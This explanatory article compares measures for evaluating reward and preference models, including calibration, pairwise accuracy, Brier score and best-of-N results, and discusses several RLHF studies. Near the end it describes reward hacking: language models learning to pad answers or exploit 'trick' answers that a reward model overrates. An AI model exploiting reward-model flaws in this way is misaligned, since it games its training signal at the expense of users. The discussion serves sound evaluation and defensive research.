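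The choice of score depends on how much the developer knows about how the preference model will be used. If every user of the assistant has a threshold close to 0.89, a score limited to thresholds near that value is the most relevant. If the same model will also rank search results, choose notifications and decide when to ask questions, the ordinary Brier score is a reasonable default. The developer should choose the range or weights before seeing the results, because for many pairs of models, each model scores better than the other over some range.

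### Measuring the strength of preferences

Neither ranking metrics nor the Brier score directly measures whether a model correctly estimates how much more a user likes one option than another. The size of that difference matters when outcomes are uncertain. For example, a traveller might have to choose between a safe connection and one that is usually better but occasionally strands her overnight. Ranking the outcomes is not enough for her to decide, because she also needs to weigh how good or bad each one is.

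Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, propose a measure called Pearson distance correlation. It is the correlation between the true and predicted absolute score differences across random pairs of options. A value of 1 means the model has learned the relative distances perfectly, and 0 means it has learned nothing about them.

Suppose three flights have true scores of 0, 1 and 3, and a model gives them 0, 2 and 3. The model ranks them correctly, so Kendall's tau is 1. But the true distances between the pairs are 1, 2 and 3, while the model's are 2, 1 and 3, and the correlation between these two sets of distances is only 0.5. A model that gave scores of 0, −1 and −3 would have a correlation of 1 despite getting every pair the wrong way round. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore intend the measure as an addition to ranking metrics. It doesn't replace the Brier score either,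 because multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change the correlation. A model that gave 0, 10 and 30 would also have a correlation of 1, although its probabilities would be far too confident.

Kaufmann and colleagues use this correlation to test a method that learns from how quickly people answer, on the assumption that faster answers reflect stronger preferences. Because some people generally answer faster than others, the method compares response times only within groups, such as one person's answers. In simulations, it matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model while using 61% to 83% as much data. The simulations were necessary because calculating the correlation requires the user's true scores, which nobody has for real people, whereas calculating a Brier score requires only the user's choices.

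## Which measure best predicts whether the model will be useful?

The best measure depends on what the system does with the model's predictions. If it picks the best of several candidates, the model only has to put them in the right order, so the natural test is how often its top pick is good. If it decides whether to act or ask the user, the probabilities themselves have to be good, and the Brier score measures how good they are. Choosing a measure is hardest for a reward model used to train a language model. Accuracy has sometimes predicted the result of training well and sometimes poorly, and researchers have barely tested the effect of calibration on its own.

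### What each use requires

**Picking the best candidate.** Suppose an assistant drafts eight replies to an email and shows the user the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N sampling. Only the order of the eight scores matters, and scores for different emails don't have to be comparable. The Brier score would penalise overconfidence that has no effect on which reply is shown. Pairwise accuracy fits this task better, though not perfectly, because it also counts mistakes about which reply is worst.

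Suppose a system can either act for the user or ask first. A wrong action has a loss of 4 and a question has a loss of 1, in whatever unit suits the user. If p is the probability that the action is right, acting has an expected loss of 4(1 − p), so the system should act when p is above 75%. If the model forecasts 90% when the true probability is 70%, the system will act. The forecast implies an expected loss of 0.4, but the true expected loss is 1.2, so asking would have been better.

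| Forecast | True probability | Decision | Expected cost | Cost of the best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.70 | Act | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | Ask | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | Ask | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Each of these forecasts is 20 percentage points off and adds 0.04 to the expected Brier score. But acting on the first wastes 0.2, acting on the second wastes 0.6, and acting on the third wastes nothing. Accuracy doesn't distinguish them either, because none of the forecasts favours the wrong action. When the costs are known, the developer should therefore also calculate the average cost of the system's decisions on held-out choices.

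**Choosing questions.** A system that asks the question with the highest information gain needs probabilities too. Suppose two plausible models of the user give option A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 on one pair of options, and 0.7 and 0.3 on another. The gains are 0.15 and 0.12 bits, so the system asks about the first pair. If both models were overconfident, with every score difference tripled, the preference order within each model would stay the same, but the gains would be 0.30 and 0.62 bits and the system would ask about the second pair.

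**Weighing several users.** Three friends are choosing between films A and B. A model gives A a 55% chance of being the favourite of each of the first two friends and a 5% chance for the third. On average, A would be the favourite of 1.15 people and B of 1.85, so the system should suggest B. If the model is overconfident about the first two and gives A a 95% chance for each, the totals become 1.95 and 1.05, and the system suggests A. The model predicts the same favourite for each person in both cases. Thies and colleagues make a related point about training AI systems for people who disagree: a calibrated model can distinguish questions on which people agree from those on which they are divided.

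### An early direct test

The most convincing way to judge a reward model is to train a language model with it and ask people whether they like the result. This is expensive, so developers usually rely on offline measures, calculated on a fixed dataset. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) tested which offline measures predict whether people will like the trained model. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training a language model with a reward model.

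The Preference Proxy Evaluations benchmark contains 16,038 human choices between answers from 20 language models. The choices come from 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers to their own question. A separate part of the benchmark has 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers that a program can check for correctness.

Frick and colleagues then used nine reward models to train nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The language model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model's top-scoring answer became the "chosen" one, and another answer, picked at random from its ranking, became the "rejected" one. Each copy trained on one reward model's pairs. Chatbot Arena visitors then cast 12,190 votes comparing the trained copies with each other and with untrained models.

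| Reward model | Accuracy on single choices | Brier score for the ranking | Users' rating of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 0.07 | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 0.10 | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 0.20 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 0.20 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 0.10 | 1189 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 62.4% | 0.11 | 1176 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56.6% | 0.07 | 1173 |
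| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 0.20 | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 0.14 | 1172 |

The original Llama model had a rating of 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced no improvement. Each rating has a margin of error of about 10 points. On the site's Elo scale, the 44-point gap between the best and worst results means users would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time.

Of the seven measures based on human preferences, accuracy best predicted the users' ratings. The Spearman and Kendall correlations, which compare the reward model's ranking of the 20 language models with the true ranking, had almost no predictive value. In the table's data, accuracy has a correlation of 0.71 with users' ratings, and the Brier score has a correlation of −0.06. Lower Brier scores are better, so the Brier score would need a strongly negative correlation to be a useful predictor.

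We can learn very little from this result about the Brier score for single choices. Frick and colleagues calculated theirs against the ranking of the 20 language models, so it measures how well a reward model predicts which language model is better overall, not which answer a person will choose. A reward model can do well on the first task and badly on the second. Skywork Gemma tied for the best Brier score despite having the lowest accuracy on single choices. The benchmark has about 84 choices for each pair of language models, and averaging over them can show which language model is better even if the reward model is often wrong about individual answers.

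The training method also made calibration irrelevant. It used only the order of each reward model's scores, so two reward models that ranked the 16 answers identically would have produced identical training pairs, even if their confidence differed. Even a Brier score for single choices would have measured calibration, which couldn't affect the outcome.

Nine reward models is also a small sample, so the 95% intervals for the correlations are wide, running from about 0.1 to 0.9 for accuracy and from about −0.7 to 0.6 for the Brier score. Without the two Athene models, which some of the same researchers helped develop, the correlation for accuracy falls from 0.71 to 0.28, so the result depends heavily on them. This isn't a sign of bias, because the voters didn't know which model had written which answer.

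A reward model's results in its weakest categories, such as maths or coding, predicted the users' ratings better than its average result did. When accuracy was the measure, the correlation reached 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a language model can exploit any area where its reward model is weak.

### Does accuracy usually predict the result?

Later studies disagree about how well accuracy predicts usefulness, partly because they test different uses. Malik and colleagues compared 113 reward models and found that accuracy on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, strongly predicts best-of-N results. This is plausible because the benchmark's main task, picking one answer out of four, is a small-scale version of best-of-N sampling. Accuracy on the original RewardBench was a much weaker predictor in one set of tests, where its correlation with best-of-N results ranged from −0.4 to 0.4, according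 to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025).

Accuracy is a less reliable guide when the reward model is used to train a language model. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The correlation between the accuracy of their verdicts and the quality of the trained language models was 0.37 on one benchmark, 0.38 on RewardBench 2 and 0.22 on the human choices from Preference Proxy Evaluations. A stricter score, which also depends on whether the reasoning is sound, had a correlation of 0.95 on the first benchmark. The comparison includes the researchers' own models, which they designed to reason well, so it may make the stricter score look better than it is.

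The result also depends on the language model being trained. Malik and colleagues found that it matters whether the reward model and the language model come from the same family. A developer who picks the top reward model on a leaderboard could therefore end up with a worse language model than one who picks a lower-ranked reward model from the language model's own family.

For systems that serve individuals, the benchmark should also measure individual preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) does this, and reports that its scores correlate significantly better than those of other benchmarks with both best-of-N and training results. It uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark and the quality of the language model that the reward model produces.

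### Do calibration and accuracy measure the same thing?

If calibration always rose with accuracy, developers would not need to measure both. Thies and colleagues tested whether it does on RewardBench 2, using reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry formula. They converted each model's scores for the four answers into the probability that each answer was the best, then calculated the ECE of those probabilities.

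Well-calibrated reward models also tended to be accurate. The association was strongest for the overall leaderboard score, though some models still did well on one measure and less well on the other. Among the categories, it was strongest for safety and "focus", which tests whether an answer stays on topic, and weakest for maths and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that safety and relevance are matters of degree, which a model's confidence can reflect, whereas one small mistake makes a maths answer wrong.

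Part of the association is probably built into the test. Each question has one correct answer, and people's disagreements play no role. Suppose every reward model gave its favourite a probability of 100%. If a model is right in a share a of the questions, its ECE over all four answers is

¼(1 − a) + ¾ × (1 − a)/3 = (1 − a)/2

This is 0.05 for a model that is right 90% of the time and 0.20 for one that is right 60% of the time. These models would be overconfident in the same way, yet their accuracy would fully determine their ECE. With real preferences, accuracy does not always determine ECE, as in the earlier example of a model that forecasts 99% when the true probability is 70%. Thies and colleagues leave the effect of calibration on trained language models to future work.

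*RewardUQ* instead combines accuracy and confidence in a single score. It compares four ways of making a reward model estimate its own uncertainty:

- an ensemble of small networks on top of a fixed language model
- an ensemble of lightweight modifications (LoRA adapters) to the language model itself
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the predictions vary
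- a Bayesian linear model on top of a fixed language model

Each method gives every answer a range of plausible scores. A prediction counts as confident if the ranges of the two answers don't overlap. The ranking score is then

C_right / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − C_wrong / ((1 − w) + 0.2w)

where w is accuracy, C_right is the share of all comparisons on which the model is confident and right, and C_wrong is the share on which it is confident and wrong.

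No method was consistently best. The language model's size and prior training mattered most. The two methods that keep the language model fixed did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model on about 26 million comparisons. With a general-purpose language model, they did worse than the adapters and dropout. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

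The ranking score is a reasonable summary, but it can favour the wrong model for a particular use. Suppose two models are both 80% accurate. One is confident about half of its right predictions and a fifth of its wrong ones. The other is confident about everything. Now let the system act when the model is confident and ask otherwise, at the costs used earlier:

| | Selective model | Always confident |
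|---|---|---|
| Ranking score (higher is better) | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Cost per 100 choices (lower is better) | 72 | 80 |

The always-confident model gets the higher ranking score but serves the user less well. The limit the researchers set on calibration error when choosing settings partly guards against this. They did not test the effect on trained language models because quirks of the training method could have obscured the comparison.

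### Does better calibration produce a better language model?

Two recent studies come closer to testing this, and their results point in different directions.

Shum and colleagues compared two reward models for coding agents that were almost equally good at picking the best of 32 attempts, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. One had a third of the other's calibration error. When they used the two to train a coding agent, the agent with the better-calibrated reward model improved smoothly, while training with the other became unstable and eventually collapsed. In a later experiment, they compared their final reward model with a poorly calibrated one on tests the agent had not trained for:

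| Share of tasks solved after training | Final reward model | Poorly calibrated reward model |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Live (Lite) | 20.4% | 12.0% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 33.0% | 21.0% |
| Multi-SWE-Bench Mini | 18.8% | 10.0% |
| Terminal Bench | 31.3% | 15.0% |

Calibration may not be the cause of these large differences. The poorly calibrated reward models were also worse at separating successful attempts from failures, with an AUC 0.095 lower in the first comparison. Poor separation alone could ruin training, because the agent would often receive high rewards for failed attempts.

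The other study found no clear benefit. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small language model on 5,584 maths problems and changed only the source of the reward. Two of the sources were judges built on the same 27-billion-parameter model. One judge, the researchers' own "decision model", had an output layer trained to give probabilities. The other used the probability that its underlying language model gave to the option "correct". Both judges went through the same calibration procedure before the small model was trained.

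| Source of reward | Brier score during training | ECE during training | Accuracy on new problems after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model | 0.077 | 0.074 | 76.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 0.106 | 0.141 | 75.5% |
| Answer key | – | – | 76.9% |
| Random rewards | – | – | 72.8% |
| No training | – | – | 72.2% |

The decision model had half the calibration error on 25,600 answers the language model wrote during training. But the language model trained with it was only 1.3 percentage points more accurate, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1. The researchers ran each condition once and make no claim about which judge is better for training. They work for the company that built the decision model, which makes their caution more credible.

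The training method explains part of this near-null result. For each problem, the language model writes eight answers, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. In 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so the language model could learn little from either judge's rewards in those groups. Training also subtracts the group's average reward, which removes some kinds of miscalibration entirely. For example, if a judge scores every answer 0.1 too low, the differences between answers stay the same, so the training doesn't change.

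Exaggerated or understated differences between scores can still matter. Suppose half of the answers are right. A judge that gives 0.9 to right answers and 0.1 to wrong ones produces scores that differ from the average by 0.4. A judge that gives 0.51 and 0.49 ranks the answers just as well, but its scores differ from the average by only 0.01. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* describes research showing that this spread, called reward variance, affects how fast a language model improves, and that a more accurate reward model with little spread may give worse results. Some versions of the training method divide by the spread within each group of answers, which would make these two judges equivalent, so whether a calibration flaw matters can depend on the training method.

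Zhou and Biyik report another null result in simulated robots, where policies trained with reward models from different methods performed similarly. None of these studies isolates the effect of calibration. A cleaner experiment would be to take one reward model, make a second version by multiplying all its score differences by three, and train a language model with each. The two reward models would have identical accuracy and AUC, so any difference between the language models would come from the reward models' confidence. Until someone does this, it seems fair to treat severe miscalibration as a warning sign in a reward model, but a small improvement in its Brier score may not produce a better language model.

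### Why a good test score can mislead

An offline measure may fail because the test pairs differ from the choices the model faces in use. Agnihotri and Kapoor compared their decision model with Skywork-Reward-V2, a conventional reward model, after giving both 100 labelled examples for calibration. On single answers to questions with checkable solutions, the decision model had the better Brier score, 0.184 against 0.217. On RM-Bench, a benchmark of preference pairs more like Skywork's training data, Skywork did much better, scoring 0.079 against 0.160. A developer who looked at only one of these benchmarks could easily pick the wrong model.

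Calibration also transfers imperfectly between subjects. When Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated the decision model on maths answers, its ECE was 0.048 on maths and 0.142 on code. Recalibrating on 100 code answers reduced the ECE on code to 0.090. The calibration transferred poorly even within maths. On problems that the language model usually got wrong, the decision model's average forecast was 28%, but only 17% of the answers were correct.

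A model can also score well on a test by using a shortcut. Frick and colleagues included a deliberately naive model that favours the longer answer. It predicted 59.8% of the human choices correctly, a higher share than three of the nine reward models in their training experiment. But on pairs where people had chosen the shorter answer, its accuracy was 6.1%. Training with such a model would teach a language model to pad its answers.

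**Optimisation finds the errors.** Even a test on realistic pairs can underestimate the damage from rare mistakes, because a system that searches for high scores also searches for answers the model overrates. Suppose a reward model orders answers perfectly, except that it gives the highest scores to the 1% that contain a certain trick, and these answers are bad. At most 2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so its pairwise accuracy is at least 98%. But the chance that the system picks a bad answer grows with the number of candidates:

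| Candidates | Chance that the top pick is a trick answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 8 | 8% |
| 32 | 28% |
| 100 | 63% |

Training can have an even stronger effect, because the language model learns to produce the trick more often. Frick and colleagues saw the problem with real reward models on coding tasks, where many picked worse answers as the number of candidates grew. Shum and colleagues saw the same problem with reward models trained on fewer than 5,000 examples. The remedy is to test with at least as many candidates as the system will use.

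When a reward model is used for training, the developer should keep testing it on the language model's newest answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor did this with an answer key that the reward model never saw. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true accuracy. If the language model had been exploiting the reward model, the reward would have risen while accuracy stagnated. Human preferences have no answer key, so the developer would have to collect new choices from people at intervals.

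The act-or-ask assistant has a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the true probability is 70% for every choice, and the model forecasts 60% for half of them and 80% for the rest. The average forecast is right, but the assistant acts only on the choices it overestimates, with an average loss of 1.2 each. The developer should therefore check how often the assistant is right *when it acts*. This is harder to measure because the assistant learns the user's preference whenever it asks, but may hear nothing after it acts. A user who says nothing may be satisfied, or may not have bothered to complain. Asking for confirmation after a small random sample of actions would give a fairer estimate.

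### Which measures to report

For every use, the held-out choices should come from the situations the system will face, and the report should state how many there are.

| Use | Main measure | Also report |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the best of several candidates | How good the top pick is, at the number of candidates used in practice | Pairwise accuracy on candidates from the same source |
| Show a ranked list | NDCG | Kendall's tau, if the whole order matters |
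| Act or ask, with known costs | Average cost of the system's decisions | How often it is right when it acts; Brier score |
| Act or ask, with unknown or varying costs | Brier score | Reliability diagram; ECE with the number of bins |
| Choose informative questions | Brier score or log loss on randomly drawn questions, after each answer | The same curve for a system that asks random questions |
| Weigh several users' preferences | Brier score for each user | Calibration for each user or group |
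| Train a language model | People's judgments of the trained model | Accuracy in the weakest category; AUC, Brier score and spread of rewards on the model's newest answers |
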